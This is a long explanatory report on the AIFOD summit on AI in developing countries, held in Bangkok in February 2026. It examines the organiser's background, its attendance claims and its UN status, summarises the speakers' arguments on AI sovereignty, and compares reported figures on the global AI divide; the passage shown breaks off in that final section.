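# The AI for Developing Countries summit in Bangkok, February 2026: inclusion and AI sovereignty

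## What was the Bangkok AI summit?

The AIFOD Bangkok Summit was a conference on artificial intelligence (AI) in developing countries, held from 4 to 6 February 2026 at the United Nations Conference Centre in Bangkok, Thailand. The AI for Developing Countries Forum (AIFOD), whose purpose is fair access to AI, organised the summit, according to Dhaka Tribune's *AIUB participates in Global AIFOD Summit* (2026). The theme was "AI for Economic Sovereignty", according to The American Bazaar's account of the opening day. Newspapers in north-east India wrote afterwards of a vision of "AI for All".

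The summit was scheduled to run from nine on Wednesday morning to five on Friday afternoon in the centre's largest room, ESCAP Hall (short for the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific). AIFOD's announcement on the UN's events site gave the aim as "transforming developing countries from AI consumers into AI creators". India Today NE's *Manipur Voice highlights AI sovereignty and inclusion at UN AI Summit* listed policymakers, technologists, civil society leaders and industry experts among the attendees. The speakers included the foreign minister of Antigua and Barbuda, a manager from the UN's information technology office, a professor from Bangladesh, a lawyer, a chamber of commerce director and the heads of several technology companies.

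The UN event page and press reports from that week date the Bangkok summit to February 2026, not November. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) is about a separate UN meeting in Barbados.

### The ideas behind the theme

Reports of the summit mention a widening digital divide, the gap between people or countries with internet connections, devices and digital skills and those without them. For example, a shopkeeper in a village without a mobile signal cannot use a smartphone to take orders and payments online.

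The AI divide is the gap in the resources needed to use, adapt and build AI, including chips, data, skilled people and money. It can persist where the digital divide has closed. For example, a city clinic may have a fast connection and new computers but no AI system that can handle its patients' language, because nobody in the country had the data or budget to build one.

In this debate, inclusion often means that AI should be useful to ordinary people everywhere. A farmer, for example, might describe a sick crop in her own language and get advice she can act on. The announcement of the World Bank's *Global AI & Digital Summit 2025* uses the word this way, with examples of "small AI" for farmers, teachers and small businesses. Governments also use it to ask for a say in the rules. At a summit in New Delhi, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the future of AI "cannot be decided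 by a handful of countries", according to United Nations in India (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected that September's speeches to the General Assembly in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* and found governments asking for both. A country can easily get one without the other. Every farmer might have a cheap chatbot, for example, while the country has no influence over how the chatbots work.

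AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide how people and companies build, run and use AI on its territory, though definitions differ.

Much of the argument about sovereignty concerns language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word, but on a far larger scale. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. A large model has billions of them.

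Training an AI model and using it to generate answers both take compute, the processing power of computer chips. Training a leading language model requires many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and few countries have that many chips in one place.

One way around this is to use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that others can download the model and run it on their own machines. A town council could use one to summarise residents' letters on a computer in its own office, without the letters leaving the building. With a closed model, the council would have to send the letters to a company's servers, perhaps on another continent.

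The council could also fine-tune its copy, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Ten years of answered planning queries might teach it the local rules and place names. Fine-tuning needs far less compute than training a model from scratch, and at least one speaker in Bangkok recommended it to developing countries as a realistic place to start.

### What the record consists of

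For an event of its reported size, the summit left a thin paper trail, and much of it comes from people who took part.

The UN event page is the strongest evidence for the dates and the hall, but it is also an advertisement. Its contact person works for AIFOD, its text is in the future tense ("will collaborate"), and it has no programme or list of speakers.

The fullest accounts are two reports in The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, one on each of the first two days. They name speakers, quote them at some length and give panel titles, but they contain small errors. The first report says the summit opened on a Tuesday, although 4 February 2026 was a Wednesday, and it wrongly expands the organiser's name as "AI for Development". Neither report includes sceptical views from attendees or outsiders. The second ends by announcing that day three would be about "Launch & Commitment".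 There is no daily report on day three, when any commitments would presumably have been made.

Regional news outlets also covered the summit, which Haobam Joyremba, a businessman from the small north-east Indian state of Manipur, attended. India Today NE ran a story about him on 7 February, and The Sangai Express, based in Manipur's capital, Imphal, published *AI for All held* (2026) the next day. Northeast Today's *Manipur's Voice at UN AI Summit* matches the India Today NE story almost sentence for sentence, and KRC Times' *Voice from Manipur at the United Nations AI Summit* gives the same facts in the same order in simpler words. All four stories share phrases about "technological lock-in", probably because somebody sent the same text to each outlet, so they count as one source for fact-checking.

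This kind of copying can introduce serious errors. Prime24Seven's *Manipur Voice Highlights AI Sovereignty at UN AI Summit* uses the headline words "Manipur Voice" as the name of a participant who addressed the forum, but no such speaker existed.

The remaining material came from participants' own institutions. The American International University-Bangladesh sent two people and issued a notice about it, which ran in The Daily Star as *AIUB joins global dialogue at AIFOD Winter Summit in Bangkok*, at greater length in Dhaka Tribune, and in The Financial Express as *AIUB participates in AIFOD summit* (2026). The Financial Express added the words "according to a statement". Kavi Global (2026), an American data analytics company, issued a press release in June about a session one of its managers had led.

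These sources are enough to settle the basic facts. The university's notice gives the same dates and venue as the UN page, and the same panel title and moderator as The American Bazaar. The three publishers had different reasons for writing. The American Bazaar is the only source for the wording of most of the speeches. The sources contain almost no information about what happened on the last day, how delegates received the speeches or whether anyone objected, and this gap is not evidence that everyone agreed.

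### How many came, and from where

The usual figures are over 600 delegates from more than 150 countries. Both deserve some suspicion, the second more than the first.

AIFOD announced before the summit that it would bring together "150+ nations". The American Bazaar repeated the figure on the first day without a headcount, as did newspapers in north-east India at the end of the summit and Kavi Global in June. None of them gave a source. A count at the summit could have matched the forecast, but a simpler explanation is that the forecast kept circulating after the event.

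The reported turnout of 600 is close to what the promoters expected, since a listing on Fintech News Singapore had invited people to join "over 500 leaders". ESCAP Hall could have held them, as it seats up to 890 in rows, according to *United Nations Conference Centre*, Cvent's listing for event planners. AIFOD's summit in Geneva in January 2025 also drew "over six hundred (600)" people, according to Caymanian Times' *AI and the Future of Work* (2025). The forum may simply attract crowds of about that size, or 600 may be the organisers' standard estimate.

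Six hundred delegates from 150 countries is an average of four per country, and 150 countries is more than three-quarters of the UN's membership. Large UN meetings draw that many countries, but with far more participants. The AI for Good summit and a related UN meeting in Geneva in 2025 had over 11,000 participants from 169 countries, or about 65 per country, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre*. About 4,000 people from 170 countries and international organisations attended the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to *Cambodia Joins Over 170 Nations to Shape Global AI Governance* (2026), from Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications.

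A closer comparison is the forum on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, ran in Bangkok in June 2025. Before the event, Pattaya Mail's *Thailand to host UNESCO Forum on ethics* (2025) gave a figure of over 800 delegates from 194 countries, again about four per country. UNESCO has 194 member states, so the announcement in effect counted every country entitled to come. Afterwards, ACN Newswire's *GFEAI 2025 Concludes Successfully* (2025) gave the organisers' tally as over 1,000 participants from "more than 100 countries". Attendance was higher than announced, but the number of countries had fallen by almost half. The same could happen to AIFOD, since it happened to a UN agency with the Thai government as its host.

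Figures for the forum's other meetings also cast doubt on the claim that 150 countries were represented in Bangkok. India Today NE's *Manipur's tech visionary represents India at global AI summit at United Nations* gives a figure of over 100 countries for the 2025 summit in Vienna. MENews247's *Global South AI pact agreed at Vienna summit* reports that representatives of over 80 countries endorsed the closing text there, though more may well have attended. The notice for the summit after Bangkok, in Time Machine's *Geneva Summit 2026*, mentions participants from "more than 50 countries", which would be a low figure to advertise if the forum had just hosted 150.

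A list of participants would show how many people and countries attended. Formal UN conferences keep one, and only people who register appear on it, according to ESCAP's *Information for Participants* (2014) for a meeting at the same centre. The website of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* has a page of featured attendees. AIFOD's page on the UN site has neither a list nor a final count, and none of the reports cites one. Several hundred people in the hall is a reasonable guess, but the figure of 150 countries is best treated as the organiser's claim.

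Even an accurate count of countries would not show how many governments took part, because a country could evidently be counted if one of its citizens had signed up. According to India Today NE, India "was represented" in Bangkok by Joyremba, founder and managing director of a private company, CubeTen Technologies. Nothing in the story suggests that the Indian government sent him. He was already involved with the event, having sat on the committee that chose the speakers for Vienna, and India Today NE says he took part in more than eight rounds of evaluation covering over 160 applications. The Bangladeshi university likewise said that its two delegates represented the university.

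Thirteen participants in the Bangkok summit appear by name across all the coverage. Only one, E.P. Chet Greene of Antigua and Barbuda, is identified as holding a post in a national government. Other officials may well have attended, since reporters name speakers but seldom audience members. Greene's country had co-hosted AIFOD's Geneva summit the year before.

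## Who organised the summit, and was it a United Nations event?

AIFOD is not a UN body. Lawyers, technology enthusiasts, humanitarian workers and academics founded it in 2023, and it has held its main meetings in UN buildings since then. The Bangkok summit took place in a UN hall and its speakers included a UN official, but neither AIFOD's event page nor the press coverage names a UN co-organiser.

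### Origins and people

The forum has published two accounts of how it began. In one, AIFOD's *The Inspiring Journey of the AI for Developing Countries Forum*, the founders met at sunset and talked over tea about communities in developing regions. It gives 2023 as the founding year but does not name the founders or the place.

The other, more specific account begins in 2023, when lawyers from 26 countries met at the UN Office at Geneva and issued a declaration on the responsible use of AI in the legal profession. Bernardo Cartoni, an Italian arbitrator who chaired the declaration's committee, recalled in AIFOD's *Fair AI for a Fair World* that the group wanted AI to narrow the gap between nations. Both accounts may be true, but the lawyers' meeting explains more about what came next.

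AIFOD, whose founders included lawyers, began with access to justice as its cause. Its *Join Our Movement*, an appeal for partners, gives the title of its planned 2024 conference as "AI for Developing Countries: Equal Access to Law". AIFOD thought AI could help people who cannot afford a lawyer, for example by explaining to a tenant whether an eviction notice is valid. By 12 February 2024 over 60 NGOs, foundations and associations had endorsed that aim, according to AIFOD's *Currently, Around 100 NGOs, Private Entities, and Individuals Rally in Support* (2024). The conference took place in July with the theme "Fair AI for a Fair World", and its programme covered data sovereignty and regulation as well as courts. By the Bangkok summit in February 2026, the theme was economic sovereignty, and the forum had moved from legal aid to the much larger question of how poor countries can build an AI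 industry.

Two older organisations helped it start. SCLA, formerly the Swiss Chinese Law Association, is a network of lawyers and company heads that says it has over 500 members and focuses on legal aid for developing countries. CIRID, the Independent Center for Research and Dialogue Initiatives, dates from 1996 and says it promotes dialogue and a culture of peace.

The Graduate Institute, a university in Geneva, lists AIFOD's founder, Tianze Zhang, as a co-founder of the Swiss Chinese Law Association, a practising Chinese lawyer and a doctoral candidate since 2019. His thesis is about legal responsibility for autonomous weapons. In 2024 he was CIRID's chief representative in Vienna. His speaker biography for the Five Islands AI Conference, *Tianze Zhang*, describes him as chief executive of ZAAN.com, a legal services platform.

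Seven volunteers organised the 2024 forum, and at least five were lawyers. Besides Zhang and Cartoni, there were Dominik Gałkowski from Poland, Peter Ruggle from Switzerland and Philip Hackett, a British barrister who became co-chair that April. Hackett also advised CIRID and belonged to SCLA. Dawid Wiktor ran publicity. Velynne Ji handled logistics and partnerships, and was the contact person for the Bangkok summit in 2026.

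Small voluntary groups often start with a few people who already know each other, but the overlap makes the forum's list of supporters less impressive than it looks. In *Closing Remarks of AI for Developing Countries Forum 2024 by Tianze Zhang*, Zhang (2024) thanked SCLA, an association he had helped to found, as "executive partner". He also thanked Gałkowski's and Ruggle's firms. He said about 150 NGOs had endorsed the initiative by then, but an endorsement can involve no more than adding a name to a form.

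The forum's most important partner outside this circle is Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state. AIFOD's *Third AI for Developing Countries Forum to Be Held on January 27-28* (2024) announced the partnership for the next meeting in Geneva. Andrea Jacobs, a lawyer from the country's Ministry of Legal Affairs, spoke at the 2024 forum. SWISDATA, a non-profit whose chief executive attended, lists her as a co-chair. Zhang thanked her country "for making our next forum possible", but did not say whether it had contributed money, formally requested the room or only lent its name.

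### Six meetings in UN buildings

AIFOD described its January 2025 meeting as its third, and Journal of Cyber Policy's *United Nations Vienna Opens AIFOD 2025 Summer Summit* (2025), a press release, describes the July 2025 meeting as the fourth. The forum therefore seems to count the 2023 lawyers' meeting as its first, which makes Bangkok the fifth.

| Date | UN premises | Participation, as reported or announced |
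|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Geneva | Lawyers from 26 countries |
| 17–18 July 2024 | Vienna | Over 330 people from more than 50 countries |
| 27–28 January 2025 | Geneva | Over 600 people from more than 100 countries |
| July 2025 | Vienna | Over 100 countries |
| 4–6 February 2026 | Bangkok | Over 600 people from more than 150 countries |
| 12–14 August 2026 | Geneva | More than 50 countries expected |

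The 2024 figures come from Zhang, the January 2025 figures from his biography, and the August 2026 figures from Time Machine's advance notice. The reported number of countries rose from 50 to 100 to 150 in nineteen months, each time given as "more than" a round number. Between January 2025 and the Bangkok summit, it rose by half while the reported number of people stayed the same. That is possible, but it is another reason to doubt the figure of 150.

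### Legal form, money and membership

AIFOD has described itself in several ways, none of which is a legal form. AIFOD's *Philip Hackett K.C. Appointed Co-Chair of the AI for Developing Countries Global* (2024) called it an "international coalition" and gave a postal address in Vienna. Zhang called it a "non-commercial, non-political platform". By 2026 its contact number was Swiss. A registered association, a company or an informal group of volunteers could use any of these descriptions. The legal form matters to donors and sponsors because it determines who is liable for debts and whether anyone has to publish accounts.

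Its income is equally hard to trace. The appeal for partners mentions no sums and directs potential sponsors to a separate sponsorship page. In the 2024 closing speech, Zhang thanked five supporting organisations by name but did not say what each had given.

 

Volunteers organised the 2024 forum, but by 2026 AIFOD's online learning site referred to a "staff team". If the forum now pays these people, it must have found a regular income, though the site does not mention one.

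Members are individuals, not governments. SWISDATA describes two grades of membership, "Frontier Explorer", which gives access to all summits, and "Senior Fellow", whose holders may lead a regional chapter or speak at high-level events. A membership committee decides on candidates after an interview. SWISDATA's account doesn't list a price for either grade.

Entry to the 2024 forum in Vienna was free, according to AIFOD's advertisement. The Bangkok event page does not list a fee or offer free entry, so it is unclear whether delegates paid. Even a modest fee would matter at a meeting about inclusion, because many delegates from poor countries already had to pay for flights and a hotel.

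### How an outside group gets a UN hall

Other outside groups also meet in the Bangkok centre. On the morning of 9 February 2026, three days after the summit closed, Microsoft held a half-day event there on AI and social impact in Thailand. Microsoft's draft agenda, *Putting People First*, is on company letterhead and lists welcome remarks by the head of ESCAP's office for South-East Asia. The United Nations' event page, also titled *Putting People First*, gives three contact addresses, two of which belong to UN staff. The contact details for the AIFOD summit are all the forum's own. These documents suggest that Microsoft's event had closer ties to the UN than the three-day AIFOD summit, which newspapers called a UN summit.

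AIFOD's event page and the press coverage don't show who applied for ESCAP Hall, who paid, whether a government or UN office had to sponsor the application, or what conditions applied to using the UN's name and emblem. If AIFOD did need a sponsor, it may have been Antigua and Barbuda, which had been its partner in Geneva and whose foreign minister spoke in Bangkok. It may also have been CIRID, which Zhang represented when opening and closing the 2024 forum. Both are guesses, and a booking form or letter of support would be better evidence.

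CIRID's possible role depends partly on consultative status, a formal link between NGOs and the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). An NGO applies to a 19-member committee, which reviews its mandate, governance and finances and makes a recommendation. The Council then decides. The status is not especially exclusive, as a single draft decision in ECOSOC (2024) covered 132 organisations.

The status has three grades, according to Investidura, a Brazilian legal website. NGOs on the "roster" can only attend the Council's meetings. Those with "special" status can also circulate written statements, and those with "general" status can speak and propose agenda items as well. dRPC, a Nigerian NGO, explains in *Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) Accredited* that its status also lets it appoint representatives to the UN's offices in New York, Geneva and Vienna.

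CIRID probably has this status. It submitted a written statement, *Human rights situations that require the Council's attention* (2025), to the UN Human Rights Council, and Zhang's title of chief representative in Vienna is consistent with it. There is no sign that AIFOD has it. Neither the forum's history nor its list of organisers mentions it, although both emphasise the forum's other connections. In any case, these rights cover taking part in UN meetings and would not make an NGO's own conference a UN event.

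### What "UN-backed" can mean

A reader who sees the words "UN AI summit" will probably imagine a meeting that the UN itself convened.

 

ECOSOC held one such meeting, a special meeting on AI, in May 2025 and later wrote to member states about it (ECOSOC, 2025). Another was the UNESCO ethics forum in Bangkok in June 2025. UNESCO chose the city, and its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, opened the forum. Governments discussed how to carry out a recommendation on AI ethics that all of UNESCO's member states had adopted in 2021.

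UNESCO also had the means to continue the work afterwards. According to The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics*, Azoulay announced a new network of national AI regulators and told delegates that over 70 countries were using UNESCO's method to assess how ready they were for AI. A recommendation is not a treaty, and UNESCO cannot force a government to follow it, but UNESCO has member states to report back to and programmes inside their ministries. AIFOD can invite ministers to speak, but any follow-up is up to them.

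There is no evidence that a UN agency co-organised the Bangkok summit or shared responsibility for its programme. The closest thing in the forum's history is an "endorsement" of its 2024 meeting by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reported in AIFOD's *AI for Developing Countries Forum Concludes with Landmark Declaration* (2024). AIFOD is the only source for the endorsement and gives no details of what UNODC endorsed. An endorsement of the 2024 meeting would not cover the 2026 summit in any case.

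UN staff also speak at conferences run by other organisations, and several have spoken at AIFOD's. Vikrant Bhatnagar of the UN's information technology office gave the keynote on the second day in Bangkok, The American Bazaar reported. In 2024 the speakers included the head of digital transformation and AI strategies at the UN Industrial Development Organization, and several UNODC staff took part. One of them, Wendy O'Brien, returned in 2025 and warned that the rush of money into AI could hide the need to invest in energy, water and "human dignity". These officials evidently thought the forum worth their time, but their presence does not mean that their agencies had approved its programme or conclusions.

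The summit was held at the UN centre in Bangkok and had a UN speaker, but no UN convener or co-organiser is known. It is therefore accurately described as "an AIFOD summit at the UN centre in Bangkok" rather than "a UN summit".

Some press reports presented the summit as a United Nations event. The Sangai Express called it a "United Nations Summit" but named AI for Developing Countries as the organiser in the next sentence. It also described Bangkok as Joyremba's third engagement "at the United Nations", after Geneva and Vienna, the two cities where AIFOD had met before. India Today NE said the summit was held "under the aegis of the United Nations". Dhaka Tribune, working from the Bangladeshi university's notice, called it the forum's Winter Summit.

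AIFOD does not claim on its Bangkok page that the UN organised the event. Some of its earlier publicity was less clear. The July 2025 press release, which listed Wiktor as the contact, had the headline "United Nations Vienna Opens AIFOD 2025 Summer Summit", although the text below described the UN office only as the venue. A hurried editor could easily conclude from the headline that it was a UN event. Such flattering headlines are common in publicity, and nothing in the record suggests that the forum intended to deceive anyone.

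A forum can be useful without a UN mandate. AIFOD's stated purpose is to make sure that AI "empowers rather than marginalizes developing nations", through partnerships, training and policy work. David Chikvaidze, a former chef de cabinet of the UN Office at Geneva, wrote in support that this aim matched the UN's mission. People from places the AI industry seldom consults have also spoken at the forum. In Vienna in 2025, Richard Malcolm Simbil, of Papua New Guinea's Ombudsman Commission, described a country of 600 islands and 800 languages, and asked how it could use AI responsibly when most of its citizens live in rural areas with few services.

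## What did the speakers and working groups say?

The speakers agreed that developing countries should have more control over the AI they use. They differed on what a country should control first and whether it could gain that control alone.

### Day one

In the opening keynote, Tshepo Machethe rejected the idea that developing countries must wait for others to include them in decisions about AI. Machethe asked whether delegates would be remembered as the generation that "exported our birthright and imported our poverty". The line refers to an old pattern of trade in which a country sells raw ore cheaply and buys back expensive finished goods. With AI, a country's people produce text, photographs and records, a foreign company trains a model on this data, and the country pays to use the model.

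The comparison is only partly fair, because a country that sells its ore no longer has it, while a weather service that lets a company copy its records still has them. But the country may not get a fair price or a say in the terms. The American Bazaar printed only a few lines of the speech, so it is unclear what Machethe wanted governments to do. It also did not give Machethe's job or employer.

E.P. Chet Greene, the foreign minister of Antigua and Barbuda, spoke at the opening ceremony about small island developing states, a UN-recognised group of countries that share problems such as tiny markets and exposure to storms. He told delegates that the Caribbean and the wider Global South had come to lead, not to observe. Leading on technology would be hard for a country of about 100,000 people, which is too small a market to influence how a company designs its chatbot. Small islands have a better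 chance of leading on rules, because each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size.

Greene had already led his country's delegation at an earlier AIFOD meeting, according to Caymanian Times. The programme in *AI for Caribbean Sustainability* (Five Islands AI Conference, 2026) lists a keynote on digital sovereignty in the Caribbean by AIFOD's founder, Tianze Zhang, and a panel with Greene half an hour later. Greene's appearance in Bangkok is therefore good evidence of a lasting partnership, but it does little to show that the forum was attracting new governments.

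The day's main panel was titled "How Can Developing Countries Build AI That's Truly Ours?" Dip Nandi, the professor from Bangladesh who moderated it, opened with figures on how few AI models and data centres poorer countries have. He then asked how much of the money made from AI would stay in the countries represented in the room.

Sebastian Werner of Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, answered that countries should host and train specialised models themselves. He also argued that only a system's designer can make sure it is impartial. This is too strong, because outsiders can test a system for bias, for example by submitting pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's home village, though they usually can't repair it. Werner also warned that a language model trained on bad data produces "very confident garbage". A clerk can't tell from the model's fluent answers that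 the records behind them were wrong, and local ownership does not solve that problem.

Sven Soomuste, who runs the Estonian company DigiLa, used his own country as an example, telling the panel that Estonia has moved 99% of its public services online. Estonia has about 1.3 million people, according to the European Commission's *Digital Public Administration factsheets* (2021), not the 1.1 million that The American Bazaar reported.

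Soomuste warned that if a country relies on outside software without owning its core workflows, AI becomes "an import bill, not national capability". A workflow is the series of steps an office takes to handle a case, such as a building permit, where a clerk might check who owns the land, compare the plans with the rules, ask for missing papers and send out a decision. If a foreign supplier builds those steps into its own product, the ministry pays every year and its staff learn little about how the system works. A ministry whose own staff design the steps can replace the AI model or change supplier without having to redesign the permit process.

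This advice is useful because a government can start on it before it can afford its own model, but Estonia's experience only partly supports it. Estonia's online services depend on a trusted digital identity and a system for exchanging information between databases. Estonia built both before today's chatbots existed, so the 99% figure is evidence about online government rather than AI. Technologists also move often between Estonia's government and its companies, whereas a poorer country may lose such people to better-paid jobs abroad. Estonia is also richer than most countries the forum serves. Its output per person in 2020, adjusted for prices, was 86% of the EU average, according to the European Commission.

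Carmen Z. Lamagna, a trustee of Nandi's university who was not on the panel, gave a more modest example. She described a Bangladeshi campus of about 15,000 students where AI predicts short-term electricity demand and solar output, according to TBS Graduates' *AIUB engages in global dialogue on responsible AI at AIFOD Winter Summit* (2026). If managers know that clouds will cut solar power in the afternoon, they can cool the buildings in the morning. This kind of forecasting does not need a large language model. The university's notice gives no figures for the savings.

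### Day two

Vikrant Bhatnagar, who heads human resources technology at the UN's information technology office, began the second day with lessons from Inspira, the UN personnel system that serves more than 40,000 staff around the world. He argued that a system of this size has to balance security with ease of access and work in very different conditions. For example, a security check that takes seconds at headquarters might lock out a colleague who shares a satellite connection with a field office. Bhatnagar concluded that international cooperation and digital autonomy can strengthen each other if countries agree on common rules.

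Inspira is a reasonable example of one system serving people in many countries, but a poor test of sovereignty, because the UN is a single employer and can tell its staff which system to use. Governments sharing a system would first have to agree on who could see the data, who would pay and what would happen if one of them left. The American Bazaar did not report what the Inspira project cost or whether any of it failed. A ministry planning its own system would probably find that information more useful than the general principles.

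Sönke Lund, a partner at the law firm Écija, moderated the next panel, on how developing countries can keep control of their data. Mikael Loefstrand, chief executive of AI Data Defense, argued that control over data matters more than where it is stored.

Erin Black, from the Canterbury Chamber of Commerce and Connect Consultancy, argued that developing countries have weak bargaining power because each has its own approach to negotiation. A large cloud company would lose little business if one small country left, but more if fifteen left at once. Black wanted countries to agree on shared negotiating principles and set up permanent regional forums, so that they would not have to build a new alliance for every contract.

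She also called for shared research infrastructure, arguing that regions can shape standards once they produce their own data and their own ways of evaluating AI. If a group of Pacific countries, for example, wrote a common test of medical advice in their languages, a company that wanted to sell a health chatbot to any of them would have to pass it. Without such a test, the countries would have to rely on the company's own results, perhaps from tests in English.

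Such a group is hard to hold together. A supplier can offer one member a generous discount to sign early, and that member may have good reason to accept, for example if a hospital needs software this year. Members also have to give up some freedom of choice to bargain together, which is awkward for a policy aimed at sovereignty. The American Bazaar's account does not include an answer from Black to either problem.

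Countries might find it easier to share buildings and machines. In a discussion separate from the Bangkok summit, reported in Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes data sovereignty and digital independence*, participants thought "data embassies" could spare smaller economies the cost of building their own data centres. Data embassies are shared facilities where countries could store data across borders while keeping authority over it. The host country would still have to keep its promise not to interfere.

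Ansu Sooful, who heads the AI company Aizatron, argued that African countries do not need to copy the infrastructure of rich ones and should introduce AI in small, practical steps that bring in money locally. He recommended local models, systems in local languages and data from connected sensors. A farming cooperative, for example, could start with a few soil-moisture sensors and spoken advice on when to water, so that it would lose little if this first step failed. It could add crop prices once farmers were using the advice.

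The World Bank has made a similar case for "small AI", which can run on ordinary phones and laptops and needs less data. This helps explain how Sooful's approach could work without huge data centres.

Sooful also said that African business leaders increasingly see cheap AI from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, as a "poison chalice". The danger is lock-in, where a supplier becomes too costly or disruptive to leave. A company might move its customer records into a cheap service and train its staff to use it. If the price then rises, leaving would mean moving the records, rewriting software and retraining everyone. But the low price is a benefit, and a small business that might close next year has little reason to worry about its suppliers in ten years' time.

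Sooful expected Africa's bargaining position to improve as African Union policies aligned with this growing awareness among businesses. The Institute for Security Studies (2026), an African research organisation, was less hopeful after the Union's Peace and Security Council discussed AI that April. It pointed to the Union's AI strategy and its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, but warned that Africa's ambitions would remain "aspirational" without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing.

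Sooful may be right about deployment but too optimistic about bargaining. An irrigation service can run on modest equipment, but a government negotiating with a large cloud provider needs another provider it could use instead, and that one may also be foreign. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, notes that Chinese investment in African data centres could put the continent's AI work on foreign-controlled infrastructure.

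The panel ended by recommending open-source tools and shared platforms, which local programmers can inspect, change and learn from.

A later session covered food and banking. Speakers discussed computer vision for livestock, which could, for instance, detect from images that a cow has started to limp. They also described using past weather data to plan planting years ahead, protecting native crops and breeds, and using data analysis to steady farm prices. Planting plans based on old weather data become less reliable as the climate changes, so they would need regular checks against recent harvests. Speakers also discussed the digital transformation of the Bank of Punjab, a Pakistani bank. The American Bazaar did not name the speakers or report any results, so it is unclear whether these were working systems, trials or plans.

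### Day three and the working groups

No published report describes the "Launch & Commitment" day, which was advertised in a Fintech News Singapore listing as the launch of "the largest coordinated effort in financial history".

Later coverage makes a large launch unlikely. Neither the newspapers in north-east India nor the Bangladeshi university mentioned a fund, pledge or signing. Kavi Global would have had good reason to publicise a historic financial launch, but its June press release does not mention one. By contrast, AIFOD's previous summit ended with the signing of a "Vienna Conference Consensus" on investment and governance, as MENews247 reported. Delegates in Bangkok may have made smaller commitments that nobody publicised.

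The summit also had several specialised working groups. Only two appear by name in the coverage, AI for Smaller Communities and AI for Governance. Haobam Joyremba, the businessman from Manipur, joined both. Nobody has published the groups' members, instructions or conclusions.

Joyremba argued in the working groups that AI could help smaller states deliver services, plan policy, work more openly and communicate with citizens, if it suited local conditions. For example, a district office might use it to sort complaints about broken water pumps and show villagers which repairs were overdue. He added that many small regions have too little digital data for language models to serve them well.

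"Smaller states" can refer to regions within a country, such as Manipur in India, or to independent countries, such as Antigua and Barbuda. Greene's government in Antigua and Barbuda can sign treaties and write its own data protection law. Manipur's government can choose software for its offices, but New Delhi conducts India's foreign relations and regulates its telecoms. Advice about sovereignty that suits a small country may therefore be of little use to a small region, which could find its national government as distant as a foreign company.

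Delegates also discussed "digital colonisation", according to India Today NE, by which they meant licence fees flowing abroad, local needs going unmet and cultural identities eroding. They wanted AI design to protect indigenous languages and traditions and, according to Northeast Today, local knowledge.

The sessions were expected to produce a single policy document. KRC Times reported that it would bring together their concerns, ideas and recommendations, and that its backers would probably seek formal acceptance from member countries. It is unclear whether each working group had to draft a chapter or the organisers planned to write the document from notes. The Sangai Express covered the same two groups but did not mention a document.

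### Where the advice conflicted

Werner and Soomuste meant different things by ownership. Werner wanted countries to run their own models, while Soomuste was mainly concerned with the work that surrounds a model. If a foreign supplier suddenly withdrew its service, a tax office with its own model could carry on, as long as it still had people who could maintain it. An office that rented its model but controlled its workflow would have to find a replacement, though it could keep its forms, records and procedures. The renting office is more exposed to a sudden cut-off, but the other may have spent its budget on a model that becomes outdated within a year. Sooful's advice to proceed in small steps suits an office that can't yet risk either outcome.

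Loefstrand criticised data localisation, the policy of requiring data to stay inside a country, arguing that local storage is merely symbolic if the government can't check who uses the data or move it elsewhere. The coverage doesn't mention anyone defending the policy, but there is a reasonable case for it, because a court can more easily enforce an order against a server in its own country than against one abroad.

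The disagreement about scale is harder to resolve. Werner advised each country to build up its own skills, whereas Black thought countries acting separately would remain weak. Countries could build their own skills and also work together, for example by sharing a data centre and a set of tests while each ministry adapts its own systems. But trained people and money are scarce, and an engineer sent to a regional centre cannot also work in their own country's tax office.

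### Who gave the advice

Six of the thirteen participants named in the coverage ran or worked for technology companies: Werner, Soomuste, Loefstrand, Sooful, Joyremba and Naomi Kaduwela of Kavi Global. Black had a business role and Lund was a lawyer. Nandi and Lamagna came from the same university, which was discussing a possible collaboration with AIFOD's founders, according to The Daily Star. Greene and Bhatnagar were the only officials, and Machethe's position is unknown.

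Several of the companies could profit from the advice. A consultancy such as Thoughtworks can earn fees when clients build their own systems, and Sooful was warning customers about much larger competitors. Joyremba's call for locally grounded AI would favour local technology companies, perhaps including his own. The advice may still be right, since people who install these systems also know where they fail.

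The clearest case is Kaduwela's session on Kavi Global's plan for national "AI Centers of Excellence", which would combine government-backed funding, local infrastructure and foreign mentors to train local staff and carry out national projects. The "5:500 Multiplier" model was meant to show how a few experts could serve hundreds of communities. Kavi Global sets up such centres for governments, but its press release includes no results from existing ones. A government considering such an offer should ask whether it could dismiss the company after three years and keep the staff, software and data.

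Several speakers criticised the large cloud companies, but no named speaker represented those companies. A cloud company could have replied to Sooful that a clinic without servers or engineers can use a rented system now, and that patients may be worse off if the clinic waits for a local one.

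## How wide is the AI divide, and were the summit's figures right?

Most of the figures that speakers quoted in Bangkok come from real publications and are roughly right, but several were quoted without the qualifications that explain what they measure. AIFOD's founder made the worst error, at the forum's previous summit. The divide is widest in investment and AI model development. It is narrower in chatbot use, at least for middle-income countries, but the poorest countries are far behind on every measure.

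### Models, venture capital and data centres

Dip Nandi, the professor who moderated the main panel, took several figures from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. The Bank sorts countries into high, upper-middle, lower-middle and low income by national income per person. High-income countries, which include AIFOD's partner country, Antigua and Barbuda, have 17% of the world's people.

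The World Bank counted where AI models came from, using a list of over 900 "notable" models going back to the 1950s. It assigned each model to the country of its first or leading contributor. The United States had 62%, other high-income countries 25% and China 13%. The American Bazaar reported that high-income countries, including the United States, "control" 87% of AI models, but that figure is their share of models by origin.

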